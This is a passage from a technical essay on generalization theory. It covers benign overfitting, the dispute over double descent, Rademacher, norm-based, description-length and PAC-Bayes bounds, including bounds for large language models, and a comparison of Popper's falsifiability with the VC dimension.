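Suppose 1,000 examples have ten useful features with variance 1, which carry a signal of strength 5, and a million useless features with variance 0.00001 each. The noise again has variance 1. The minimum-norm fit reproduces every noisy outcome, but its excess error is only about 0.011. If we knew which ten features were useful, ordinary least squares on those alone would have an excess error of 0.010.

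The useless features make this possible. There are so many that each training example has a direction almost to itself, and the fit can absorb that example's noise along it. A new example has hardly any component in that direction, so the absorbed noise barely affects its prediction. The million useless features also act like a ridge penalty of 10, their total variance, on the useful coefficients. With 1,000 examples, this penalty shrinks those coefficients by only 1%.

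Changing the numbers shows what can go wrong:

- With 2,000 useless features instead of a million, and the same total variance, the noise has too few directions to spread over. It then adds about 1 to the error.
- With a million useless features of variance 0.001, the implied penalty is 1,000. It halves the useful coefficients and adds about 1.25.
- With 500 useful features instead of ten, the noise would be costly even for ordinary least squares, which would have an excess error of about 1.

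For a model to fit noise with little harm to its predictions, the data must have a few strong directions that contain the signal and a great many weak ones whose total variance is small compared with the number of examples, n. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* gives an example in which the variances fall exponentially to a small constant floor. The harm from fitting the noise vanishes as n grows if the number of features grows faster than n and the total variance of the floor grows more slowly than n, as long as that total isn't exponentially small. If the floor is too low, the model has to fit the noise along the stronger directions, which raises test error.

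These results assume that the true relationship is linear. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (Shamir, 2022) shows that if it isn't, the minimum-norm fit is generally not the best linear predictor, even when the variances are ideal. The fit works like a weighted regression that gives less weight to examples whose weak features are large. In a large sample, the choice of weights doesn't affect the coefficients if the true relationship is linear, but it does otherwise. Much less is known beyond linear regression, and *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) says this is true even of linear classification.

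Harmless interpolation also requires inputs that differ from the training inputs. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, points out that an exact fit predicts the old noisy outcome at each training input. Its expected squared error on a new outcome there is therefore twice the noise variance, whatever the model. The degree-9 polynomial in the coin-toss example had exactly this error, 2.00, and adding parameters could not have lowered it, so a second descent is impossible in that setting. Curth suggests that statisticians did not notice double descent earlier partly because much of classical statistics measured error at the training inputs.

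When inputs recur, a model that memorizes outcomes will repeat their noise in new predictions. If a survey records age only in broad bands, for example, many new respondents will have the same recorded inputs as earlier ones. Curth also objects to the name "benign overfitting", because "overfitting" implies that predictions suffer, and prefers "benign interpolation".

### The dispute over the horizontal axis

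A double descent curve plots test error against the number of parameters. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue in *A U-turn on Double Descent* that in the experiments without neural networks, researchers add parameters in two different ways, and that the second descent begins where they switch from one to the other.

Decision trees are the clearest case. A tree sorts examples into groups, called leaves, and predicts the average outcome in each. Belkin and colleagues first added leaves to a single tree. Once the tree fitted the training data and could grow no further, they added parameters by averaging more full-grown trees. When Curth and colleagues varied one quantity at a time, the double descent disappeared. Test error fell, or fell and then rose, as they added leaves to a fixed number of trees, and it only fell as they averaged more trees with a fixed number of leaves. They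 could move the peak in test error, or remove it, by switching earlier from adding leaves to adding trees. Boosting, which builds each new tree to correct the errors of the previous ones, gave the same result.

In linear regression the switch is harder to see, because the only visible change is that p increases. Curth and colleagues prove that above the threshold, the minimum-norm fit is identical to a two-step procedure that first compresses the p features into n combinations without using the outcomes, then runs ordinary least squares on those combinations. Up to p = n, each new feature adds a coefficient for least squares to fit. After that, the number of fitted coefficients stays at n, and new features only improve the combinations. They separated the two effects by choosing the number of combinations themselves. This let them produce a peak in test error at other values of p, or several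 peaks, even in models that never fitted the training data exactly.

They also propose a different quantity for the horizontal axis. All these methods predict with a weighted sum of the training outcomes, where the weights depend on the new input. Their effective number of parameters is

n × the average, over the new inputs, of the sum of the squared weights.

For a k-nearest-neighbour average, the new measure equals n/k, as does the covariance definition used earlier for regression. Unlike that definition, the new measure can also be calculated at new inputs. At the training inputs it equals n for every linear method that fits the data exactly, so it cannot distinguish between such fits. When test error was plotted against the measure calculated at new inputs, the second descent moved back to lower values of the measure and the curves became U-shaped again.

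This is good evidence that the raw parameter count is misleading, but weaker evidence that the new measure explains test error. If the weights do not depend on the outcomes, the sum of squared weights is the variance of the prediction divided by the noise variance. The new horizontal axis then measures variance, which is also part of the error on the vertical axis. For the least-squares table with 100 examples, the new measure gives 100 effective parameters at p/n = 0.5, then 900, 1,000, 100 and 11 as p/n increases. The models with 50 and 200 features both have 100 effective parameters, but their excess errors are 1.00 and 3.50 because the larger model also has bias.

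Curth and colleagues deliberately left out deep networks, and Sterkenburg and colleagues still list this in 2026 as a limit of their argument. Two later papers from the same group partly address it. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar, 2024) approximates a network's training by a long series of small linear steps, so that a trained network's predictions can also be written as weighted sums of training outcomes. According to Curth, networks that interpolate without harm use substantially fewer effective parameters on new inputs than on training inputs, as do random forests and linear regressions. The paper on networks examines a few selected examples, so how general this is remains open.

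### Effective dimensionality

Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, take a different approach, which they apply to deep networks directly. They look at how sharply the training loss (the quantity that training minimizes) curves upwards when the trained weights change. The matrix of second derivatives of the loss, called the Hessian, has one eigenvalue λᵢ for each of a set of perpendicular directions in the space of weights. A large eigenvalue means that the data pin the weights down along that direction, and an eigenvalue near zero means that the weights can move along it without affecting the fit. Effective dimensionality counts the directions that the data have pinned down:

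N = λ₁/(λ₁ + z) + λ₂/(λ₂ + z) + …,

where z is a positive constant. Directions with λ far above z count as about 1, and those far below it count as about 0. The formula has the same form as the effective number of parameters in ridge regression.

Moving a network's weights in many directions can leave its predictions unchanged. Maddox and colleagues trained a small network with 2,181 weights to separate two classes of points in the plane, then moved the weights a distance of about 10, half the length of the weight vector, along the 500 flattest directions. The network still classified every point the same way. Moving the weights by only 0.1 along the three steepest directions visibly changed the decision boundary.

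In their main experiment, they trained a standard image network, ResNet18, at many widths on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 image categories. As the network got wider, test loss fell, rose and fell again. Once training loss was close to zero, effective dimensionality closely followed test loss, although they had computed it from the training data alone, using the 100 largest eigenvalues. The share of misclassified test images showed no double descent until they corrupted 20% of the labels. In a second experiment, they varied depth as well as width. Among networks with near-zero training loss, wide and shallow ones had high effective dimensionality and high test loss, while deeper ones had lower values of both, even with the same number of parameters.

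The Hessian-based measure tracks test loss only among models that already fit the training data well. It also depends on the network's parameterization. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the function unchanged but alters the Hessian. Comparisons therefore make sense only between networks with the same parameterization.

Curth and colleagues raise a more serious objection, that effective dimensionality cannot explain double descent even in linear regression. Without a penalty, z goes to zero and N counts the nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian, so it stays at n once p exceeds n. If z is fixed above zero, adding features still can't reduce N, because adding a feature to a least-squares problem never lowers any eigenvalue. For 100 examples with equal-variance features and z = 1, N is about 49 with 50 features, 99 with 200 and 99.9 with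 1,000.

Maddox and colleagues nevertheless plot a fall in N for a linear model with 200 examples, and Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, repeats their explanation for both linear models and networks. He writes that adding features spreads the signal over more parameters, so the data determine each one less strongly. This is true of individual coefficients, but N counts directions, and in least squares it can fall only if z or the scale of the features also changes. The ResNet18 results do not depend on this argument, since widening a network changes its features and the solution that training finds. Those results show a correlation between curvature and test loss but do not prove that one controls the other.

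## Error bounds that depend on the data and the trained model

Effective dimensionality tracks test loss in some experiments, but it does not come with a proven bound on the error. Several other quantities do, and unlike the number of weights or the VC dimension, they depend on the training data, the trained model or both. In the formulas below, n is the number of training examples and δ is the permitted probability that the bound fails.

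### Rademacher complexity

Suppose we toss a coin for each training input, record +1 or −1, and look for the classifier in the class that best matches the tosses. If its outputs are also +1 or −1, we can measure the match by the average of toss times output. This average is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if half the outputs match. The Rademacher complexity, written Rad here, is the expected value of the best match when we keep the inputs fixed and repeat the tosses. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class satisfies

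true risk ≤ training error + Rad + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

For example, the threshold rule "+ if z is at least a, else −" can match three of the four possible pairs of tosses on two points. Its best average on the fourth pair, + then −, is 0, so Rad is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.75. The one-parameter sine rule can usually match all four pairs on the same two points, which gives a Rad of 1.

Rad depends on the actual training inputs, so it can be small even when the VC dimension is large. Suppose linear classifiers take 1,000 features, but all 10,000 training examples lie in a ten-dimensional plane. The VC bound uses h = 1,001 and allows a gap of 0.63. But on these examples, the classifiers produce no more labellings than classifiers with ten features would. If a class produces N labellings of the data, a lemma by Pascal Massart gives Rad ≤ √(2 ln N/n), which is 0.13 here. With δ = 0.05, the whole bound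 allows a gap of 0.17, and using it doesn't require knowing about the plane in advance.

Rad ignores the training labels, though, which is why it did not help with the networks that fitted random labels.

### Norms and margins in deep networks

For linear functions whose weight vector has length at most 1, the best match with the coin tosses is the length of the average of the inputs, each multiplied by its toss (+1 or −1). If the inputs have length at most R, the random signs make most of the sum cancel, and the average's typical length is at most R/√n. The term 2R/(Δ√l) in the earlier margin bound comes from this calculation, which does not involve the number of weights.

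Neyshabur and colleagues examined similar measures for deep networks. They define the margin of an example as the score of the correct category minus the highest score of any other category. As in Bartlett's 1998 bound, weight size means little without the margin. Training also tends to keep increasing the weights after training error reaches zero, so their size partly reflects when training stopped. One of the measures, for a network with d layers and margin γ, is

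capacity ∝ (1/γ²) × 4|W₁|² × 4|W₂|² × … × 4|W_d|²,

where |Wᵢ|² is the sum of the squared weights in layer i. Capacity here means roughly the number of examples needed for a small gap.

Neyshabur and colleagues trained a convolutional network on subsets of CIFAR-10 with either true or random labels. All four norm-based measures they tried were higher for the networks trained on random labels, and the difference grew with the number of training examples. These measures therefore distinguish between the two cases, even though the VC dimension is the same in both.

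The numbers are far too large to give useful bounds. If each of five layers has a sum of squared weights of 100 and the margin is 10, the formula gives about 100 billion examples.

*the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter tested such bounds in 2019. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. With more training images, test error fell but the published bounds rose, because the weights grew fast enough to outweigh the effect of the extra images on the bounds.

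### A classifier that defeats uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter also proved that loose formulas are only part of the problem. Their example is a linear classifier whose inputs have a signal part and a noise part.

Each label is +1 or −1, and each input is the sum of a signal and noise. The signal is the label times a fixed vector with squared length 1/2,000. The noise has 100,000 independent, normally distributed coordinates with variance 1/100,000, so its squared length is close to 1. We train on 1,000 examples with one step of gradient descent from zero, which makes the weights proportional to the sum of label times input over the training set. The classifier is right about an example when its output has the same sign as the label.

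| Example | From the signal | From its own noise | Total, give or take 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Training | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Training, with the noise part reversed | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The 0.1 is the standard deviation of the contribution from the other examples' noise. The classifier is therefore wrong on fewer than one in a million new examples but misclassifies almost every reversed training example.

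The noise is symmetric around zero, so the reversed training set is exactly as probable as the original. If a uniform bound holds with 95% probability, it holds for both sets at once with at least 90% probability. The trained classifier belongs to the class, and its true risk is almost 0 while its error on the reversed set is almost 1. Any uniform bound on the difference between risk and error must therefore be almost 1 or larger. Restricting the class to classifiers that training produces from typical samples doesn't help, because this classifier is one of them. The margin bound is 1.6 here.

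Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. They trained it to distinguish points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.1. Test error fell as they added examples. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all of them. Its decision boundary bulged around each training point, although it mostly ran between the spheres near new points.

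The argument concerns bounds on the gap in both directions, so in principle it might not apply to a bound that only limits how far true risk exceeds training error. According to the LessWrong post, however, Nagarajan and Kolter showed that many bounds presented as one-sided are no smaller than a two-sided bound, and later attempts to find better one-sided bounds have had little practical success. Nagarajan and Kolter's examples are also artificial, so they do not prove that every uniform bound must fail for networks trained on photographs.

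### Description length

Another approach gives each function its own bound. Before seeing the data, we choose a code that assigns a string of bits to every function we might want to describe, such that no string is the beginning of another. If a function takes C bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true risk ≤ training error + √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)),

for all functions at once. The proof changes one step of the earlier argument for finite classes. Instead of dividing δ equally among the functions, we allow a function with C bits a failure probability of δ/2^C. The shares add up to at most δ because the sum of 1/2^C over such a code is never more than 1. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each function with its own share gives the formula.

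Suppose a network with a million weights learns to sort 50,000 examples into two categories. At 32 bits per weight, describing the network takes 32 million bits, and the formula gives a maximum gap of 14.9. Suppose instead that, before seeing the data, we use a short program to generate random starting weights and 1,000 random directions in the space of weights. Training only sets how far the weights move in each direction, and we round each distance to one of 16 values. All million weights still change, but we can describe the result in 4,000 bits. With δ = 0.05, the maximum gap is 0.17, so a training error of 5% guarantees a true risk of at most 22%. If we want to choose the number of directions after seeing the data, from 1 to 1,000, recording that choice takes ten more bits.

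The bound is also sensible for random labels. Fifty thousand labels chosen by coin toss contain 50,000 bits, and no code chosen beforehand can describe most such sequences in far fewer. A model that reproduces the labels therefore needs about 50,000 bits. For that many bits, the formula allows a gap of 0.59 between training and test error, which is more than the 0.5 error rate expected from guessing.

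In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) compressed networks this way, by rounding their coordinates within a low-dimensional subspace. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* reports that they proved that a network with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, with at least 95% probability.

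The guarantee covers the compressed model, which may differ from the one that training produced. In the example with signal and noise, no code can give a useful bound for the trained classifier, because description-length bounds hold for every function at once and so must also cover the reversed training set. Deleting the 100,000 noise weights gives a different classifier, which may have a short description and predicts even better.

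### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds replace the single model with a probability distribution Q over weights. Before training, we choose another distribution P, the prior. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

average true risk ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)).

Both averages are over models drawn from Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far Q is from P, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Suppose the prior for one weight is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and after training its distribution is normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. This weight adds 1.9 nats, or 2.8 bits, to the KL. A weight that can keep its prior distribution without harming the predictions adds nothing. A network with many weights can therefore have a small KL if the data determine few of them precisely.

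Early bounds of this type were mostly vacuous. In their workshop slides *Studying generalization in deep learning via PAC-Bayes*, Džiugaitė, Roy and colleagues (2019) attribute this to the KL divergence being large in almost all applications. Džiugaitė and Roy (2017) had avoided this problem by searching numerically for a Q with a low bound, and obtained informative bounds for two-layer networks with many more parameters than training examples. For digits with random labels, their bounds were vacuous, as they should be.

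One can also apply the idea to functions instead of weights. If Q is the prior restricted to weight settings that fit the training data exactly, then KL is −ln p, where p is the probability that weights drawn from the prior fit the data. For random binary labels, p averages 2^(−n), which again gives a vacuous bound. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) estimated p for networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and obtained bounds that correlated well with the true error. This approach assumes that training picks almost uniformly among the weight settings that fit, so the bound may fail if that assumption or the estimate of p is wrong.

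### Comparing the measures with observed gaps

A bound can be far too high and still rank networks correctly. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2020) tested this by comparing over 40 measures with the observed gaps between training and test error in more than 10,000 convolutional networks trained with different settings. Several norm-based measures ranked networks in the wrong order. Measures of sharpness, which is how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly, were among the best.

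Later that year, Džiugaitė and colleagues objected in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that averaging over many comparisons can hide complete failures. They tested each measure under its least favourable conditions and found that none was reliable throughout. In 2024, Gastpar and colleagues proved a more general limit in *Fantastic Generalization Measures Are Nowhere to Be Found*. When a model class is rich enough to fit the training data in many ways, no bound computed only from the training data and the trained model can be close to the true risk for every learning method and every distribution.

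### Bounds for language models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and its loss is usually minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. The description-length bound is harder to apply to language models because this loss has no upper limit and the tokens in a document depend on one another.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, solved the first problem by mixing the model's prediction with a small share α of uniform guessing, which limits the loss to log₂(V/α) bits for a vocabulary of V tokens. They avoided the second problem by treating each whole document as one example. Their bounds were the first informative ones for language models and covered models with more than 800 million parameters.

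Counting each document as one example leaves few examples, so the models had to be very small after compression. In a follow-up paper, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) note that these compressed models wrote ungrammatical text. They count tokens instead, using an inequality for sequences in which each item may depend on the earlier ones. This produced informative bounds for models as large as the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2-70B, compressed only by rounding the weights after ordinary training.

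A rough calculation shows why this works. At 2 bits per weight, LLaMA2-70B takes 140 billion bits, but the data set contains 1.2 trillion tokens, so the square root in the bound is about 0.20. This is multiplied by the range of the loss, which is about 18 bits for a vocabulary of 32,000 and α = 0.1. The bound therefore allows a gap of 3.7 bits per token, while uniform guessing has a loss of 15 bits per token.

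The token-level bound gives a weaker guarantee. It limits the model's expected error if the next token were drawn again in contexts from the training data, but guarantees nothing for new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that many different tokens can follow most contexts, so memorizing the one that did is not enough to predict well when the token is redrawn. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, an estimate of the quantity they bound had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks.

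Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, sharpened the token-level bound by using the variation of the loss. They studied the Pythia family of models at points in training where there were about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the best ratio for a given computing budget. The main quantity in their bound is

complexity = (parameters/tokens) × bits per parameter × ln 2,

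plus a negligible term. In their typical case, with 3 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000, this is about 1/9, and the bound allows a gap of about 1.8 nats per token. Training loss is around 2 nats and guessing costs 11. In other words, the model is about as uncertain on its training data as if it were choosing among 7 equally likely tokens, and the bound guarantees about 45.

So the parameter count appears again in this bound, multiplied by the precision and divided by the amount of data. In the Pythia experiments, the precision was fixed at 4 bits per parameter and the number of tokens grew in proportion to the number of parameters, so this complexity term did not change with model size. The bound on the loss still improved with scale, mainly because larger models had lower training loss. The allowed gap shrank much less. In the formula that Finzi and colleagues fitted, the part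 of the gap due to variation in the loss falls by only about 0.1 nats between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, while the two largest parts, about 2 nats together, stay the same.

They also estimated how much information a model absorbs from how quickly its loss falls during training. This estimate grows roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, which would make the gap the bound allows shrink with scale. For the Pythia models, it gave worse bounds than counting bits directly, and it should give better ones only above around 20 to 30 billion parameters. The estimate also includes a step that is not a strict bound.

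More recent work uses shorter descriptions of the model. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts active features inside a model instead of weights. For GPT-2 Small, which has about 24,000 active features, the bound is 14.8 bits per token with 200,000 calibration samples. That is slightly better than the 15.6 bits for guessing but twice the training loss of 7.4. With 32,000 samples, the bound rises to 20.1 bits, which is vacuous because it is worse than guessing. The bounds for the larger Gemma-2B are 13.6 and 15.4 bits, both below its guessing level of 18.0.

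When people adapt an existing model, they need to describe only what they change. A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 312 bits if the prior treats every prompt as equally likely. With 100 examples, the bound on the gap between training and test error is then 1.05, which is vacuous because error rates can't exceed 1. If the prior assigns higher probability to plausible prompts, so that each token takes 3 bits, the bound falls to 0.47. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) uses more informative priors for this reason.

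The tightest results so far are for fine-tuning. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as math and programming. The bound depends on the final model's description, not on how the model was found, so they first trained a large update without tight limits, then trained a tiny update to imitate it and rounded the result to five levels. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the original model's accuracy and only 6 to 11 points below the final model's measured accuracy.

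These bounds treat the original model as given, so its 4 billion weights add nothing to the description. This is valid only if that model does not depend on the fine-tuning examples. If its pretraining text included some of those questions, the guarantee would not strictly hold. Zhu and colleagues also point out that the bounds do not cover questions from a different source, and that nobody has shown that such small updates work for much larger models.

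### Wilson's position

Andrew Gordon Wilson, a co-author of several of these papers, argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that bounds of this kind already account for the behaviour of large networks. In his view, VC dimension and Rademacher complexity fail because they penalize a model class for everything it could express. He recommends combining a very flexible class with a soft preference, which favours some functions without ruling any out.

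His simplest example is a high-degree polynomial with a penalty on each squared coefficient that grows with the power of x, so the fit uses high powers only when the data require them. In his experiments, a degree-15 polynomial with this penalty did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalized degree-15 polynomial, for every sample size and all three true curves he tried. A degree-150 version fitted simple patterns sensibly and could also fit pure noise exactly.

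Wilson thinks that large networks similarly tend to learn simple functions, even without an explicit penalty, because weight settings that give simple functions take up far more of the weight space than settings that overfit. He cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until the training loss was low, and the resulting networks generalized about as well as normally trained ones. He responds to the complaint that the bounds describe unrealistically compressed models by arguing that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that recent bounds for language models need only ordinary rounding.

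Evidence is mixed for his claim that larger networks can be stored in less memory after training. The 2023 paper on language models found that larger models compressed better with its method. But in the LLaMA experiments of Lotfi and colleagues, larger models had larger compressed sizes, as well as lower training loss.

Sterkenburg and colleagues observe that Wilson's main theorem is essentially structural risk minimization with description length as the penalty, so it departs less from Vapnik's work than it may seem. They also object that the bound is tight only if the functions that fit the data have short descriptions in the chosen code, which is an assumption about the data. Wilson accepts that real data must have such structure and cites evidence that they do.

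Noisy labels cause a more technical difficulty. Suppose 10% of two-way labels are wrong at random and a model fits all of them. Its true risk is then at least 0.10, and in the benign cases of the previous section it can be close to that. But the model's description must include which labels are wrong, which takes at least 0.47 bits per example on average. Whatever the sample size, the description-length formula therefore gives a bound on the gap of at least 0.40, or 0.28 in a sharper version for models with no training errors. These bounds are correctly lower for fitting some noise than for fitting only noise, but they cannot show that the harm from fitting some noise is close to zero.

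## Parameters, simplicity and falsifiability

Karl Popper preferred theories with few parameters because he thought they were easier to refute, a reason that does not rely on prediction error. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (published in German in 1934 and in English in 1959), he argued that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. For example, a single white raven would refute the claim that all ravens are black, though no number of black ravens can prove it. Popper equated a theory's simplicity with how easily it can be refuted. Corfield and colleagues quote his claim that the number of freely adjustable parameters in a set of curves is "characteristic for the degree of falsifiability". He wrote that scientists should prize simple theories because they have more empirical content and are easier to test.

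*A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* (Buchholz and Raidl, 2022) describes Popper's example of two hypotheses about a law of nature, that it is linear and that it is quadratic. Every linear function is a quadratic one whose squared term has a coefficient of zero, so any observations that refute the quadratic hypothesis also refute the linear one. It takes at least three points to refute the linear hypothesis and at least four to refute the quadratic one.

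In *Inductive Principles of the Search for Empirical Dependences* (1989), Vapnik credited Popper with the idea that one can justify a method of induction only if it could fail, meaning that for some sets of propositions it finds no general rule. A class can never fail in this way on points that it shatters.

In his later lecture slides, Vapnik contrasts two versions of Occam's razor. The usual one is to explain the facts with no more parameters than necessary. His own is to explain them with a function from the class with the smallest VC dimension, which he also describes as choosing a model "easy to falsify". Sterkenburg notes that Vapnik went further in a 1998 book, where he called the usual razor "misleading" and suggested perhaps discarding it from statistical theory.

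### Two ways to count refuting points

Popper defined the dimension of a theory as the number d such that no d observations can refute it, although some d + 1 observations can. If the observations are labelled points, they refute a class when no function in it produces their labels. We can then state both dimensions in terms of shattering:

- Popper's dimension is the largest d for which the class shatters *every* set of d points.
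- The VC dimension is the largest h for which the class shatters *some* set of h points.

Popper's dimension is one less than the smallest number of points that can refute the class when placed as unfavourably as possible. The VC dimension is one less than the smallest number of points that can refute the class wherever they lie, given the right labels. With infinitely many possible points, Popper's dimension can therefore never exceed the VC dimension. For lines in the plane, Vapnik's slides give the number of points needed under the VC definition as four. Popper's definition needs only three, because three points on a straight line with the labels +, −, + are enough to refute the class.

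The same three points refute flat boundaries in any number of dimensions, while any two distinct points can be separated. For d inputs, with d at least 2, Popper's dimension is therefore 2 and the VC dimension is d + 1, or 101 for 100 inputs. Popper's dimension stays at 2 as the number of parameters grows, which contradicts his claim that it depends on how many parameters we may freely choose.

The claim does hold for polynomials. A curve of degree k can pass through any k + 1 points with different inputs, but not through every set of k + 2. So Popper's dimension is k + 1, the number of coefficients.

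### Ellipses and sine curves

Popper gave the theory that all planets move in ellipses a dimension of five, which is the number of free parameters of an ellipse in the plane: two for the position of its centre, two for the lengths of its axes and one for its tilt. But no straight line crosses an ellipse more than twice, so three observed positions on a straight line would refute the theory. Its dimension by Popper's definition is therefore two, as Corfield and colleagues point out.

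Allowing for measurement error repairs the definition for flat boundaries, where it raises Popper's dimension to d + 1, but not for ellipses. Nobody can measure positions precisely enough to know that three points lie exactly in a row, so a very long ellipse could pass close enough to all three. But if one of four points lies well inside the triangle formed by the other three, no ellipse comes close to all four, so the dimension rises only to 3.

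In the table, the circle and ellipse rules label points inside the curve + and points outside it −. The "inexact points" column excludes refutations that depend on an exact coincidence, such as three points lying on a straight line.

| Rule | Free parameters | Popper's dimension | Popper's dimension, inexact points | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of a degree-9 polynomial, one input | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
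| Line in the plane | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Circle in the plane | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Ellipse in the plane | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Sine rule, positive inputs | 1 | 3 | infinite | infinite |

Popper's figure of five for ellipses is also their VC dimension. Ellipses can shatter five points on a circle, because a slight change to the circle can produce an ellipse that passes just inside or just outside each point independently. They cannot shatter any set of six points.

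Popper also compared theories in another way, counting one as more falsifiable than another if everything that refutes the second also refutes the first. By this test, "all heavenly bodies move in circles" is more falsifiable than "all planets move in ellipses". His dimension does not distinguish circles from ellipses, whether or not measurement is exact, but the VC dimension does.

Popper described sine oscillations as simple, and Corfield and colleagues object that he did not consider how many points it takes to refute them. Their objection relies on the overstated claim that the sine rule shatters every finite set of distinct points. In Burges's counterexample, the rule cannot give the points z, 2z, 3z and 4z the labels 1, 1, 0, 1, so four points can refute it. The rule does shatter any three distinct positive inputs, since each of the eight labellings occurs for at least 1/24 of the values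 of the parameter. By Popper's definition, its dimension on positive inputs is therefore 3, the same as for the sign of a quadratic, so he could consistently call it fairly easy to refute.

That defence requires exact measurement. Any finite set of points, including Burges's four, has another set arbitrarily close to it that the rule shatters. If we know the inputs only approximately and the rule's parameter can be arbitrarily large, no finite number of observations can refute the rule.

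### Was Popper wrong?

One of the two verdicts Corfield and colleagues consider is that Popper was wrong to treat the number of parameters, the number of refuting points and simplicity as measures of the same thing. They say the philosopher Peter Turney had also noticed this mistake in 1991.

The more charitable verdict is that Popper was describing a different activity. In VC theory, the learner passively receives examples from a fixed source and wants to predict further examples from the same source. Popper's scientist deliberately looks for the observation most likely to refute the theory. Suppose someone proposes that a flat boundary separates men from women by weight, height and waist size. The class of such boundaries has VC dimension 4, so some sets of four people can be separated correctly whatever the sex of each person. But if a tester has found a woman of 60 kg, 160 cm and 80 cm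 and a man of 70 kg, 170 cm and 90 cm, then finding a woman of 80 kg, 180 cm and 100 cm refutes the proposal, because the man lies exactly halfway between the two women and no flat boundary can separate him from both.

The charitable reading also explains why the two dimensions respond differently when a theory covers more cases. A wider domain can lower Popper's dimension but never raise it, because a tester has more places to look for a refutation. The VC dimension never falls and may rise, because the wider domain may contain a larger set that the class can shatter. For example, lines have a VC dimension of 2 when they classify points along a straight road and 3 when they classify points anywhere in the plane.

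However, this reading does not explain Popper's figure of six points for ellipses, since a tester who can choose where to look needs only three. Vladimir Cherkassky, who works on learning theory, also disputes that Popper had only active testing in mind. In *Vladimir Cherkassky Responds on Foundations of Simplicity*, he reads Popper's discussion of polynomial curves as being about choosing the best model for a given set of data, as in machine learning.

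In the first version of their comparison, *Popper, Falsification and the VC-dimension* (2005), Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik conclude that only a generous interpretation can clear Popper of serious mistakes, and that there is no evidence he saw the need for one. They also point out that because he denied that passing tests makes a theory more probable, he could not say why we should rely on a well-tested theory to predict the next solar eclipse. They suggest that learning theory could have helped him, because its guarantees concern how accurate a theory's predictions will probably be, without assigning a probability to its truth.

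Yevgeny Seldin and Schölkopf (2013) developed the charitable reading in *On the relations and differences between Popper dimension, exclusion dimension and VC-dimension*. They looked for a closer match in learning with membership queries, where the learner chooses an input and asks for its label. Choosing inputs can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. For instance, a learner can find a threshold among 1,000 ordered points with only ten queries if each one halves the remaining possibilities. They derive relations between Popper's dimension, the VC dimension and the exclusion dimension, which comes from the theory of queries, but they still describe the concepts in that field as distant from Popper's.

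Buchholz and Raidl reject the comparison with VC dimension altogether for neural networks. They argue that VC dimension doesn't account for how training arrives at a function step by step, that it reveals little about networks large enough to fit random labels, and that it applies to a class of functions, while Popper's simplicity applies to a single hypothesis. The last objection is the weakest, because what Popper calls a single theory is a model class in Vapnik's sense. "All planets move in ellipses", for example, leaves the size and shape of each orbit open. Buchholz and Raidl instead compare training a network to falsification, because training rejects functions with higher error and tends to move towards simpler ones. This comparison requires a notion of simplicity for individual functions, which VC theory does not provide.

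### Simplicity as a property of a class

Sterkenburg argues that VC dimension is a reasonable measure of the simplicity of a class of classifiers, but not of a single classifier. Suppose two people each write down 1,000 classifiers before seeing any data. One person's classifiers have short formulas, and the other's have formulas that fill a page. With 10,000 examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives both people the same guarantee: with 95% probability, no classifier on the list has a gap above 0.023 between its training error and its true error. The computer scientist Judea Pearl wrote in 1978 that the simplicity of the individual functions was "only incidental" to such results.

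Simplicity is also hard to define for a single function, because if a function has a short description in one language, we can always design another language in which its description is long. The VC dimension avoids this problem because it depends only on which labellings the class of functions can produce. A change of description can affect it only by changing how the inputs are represented.

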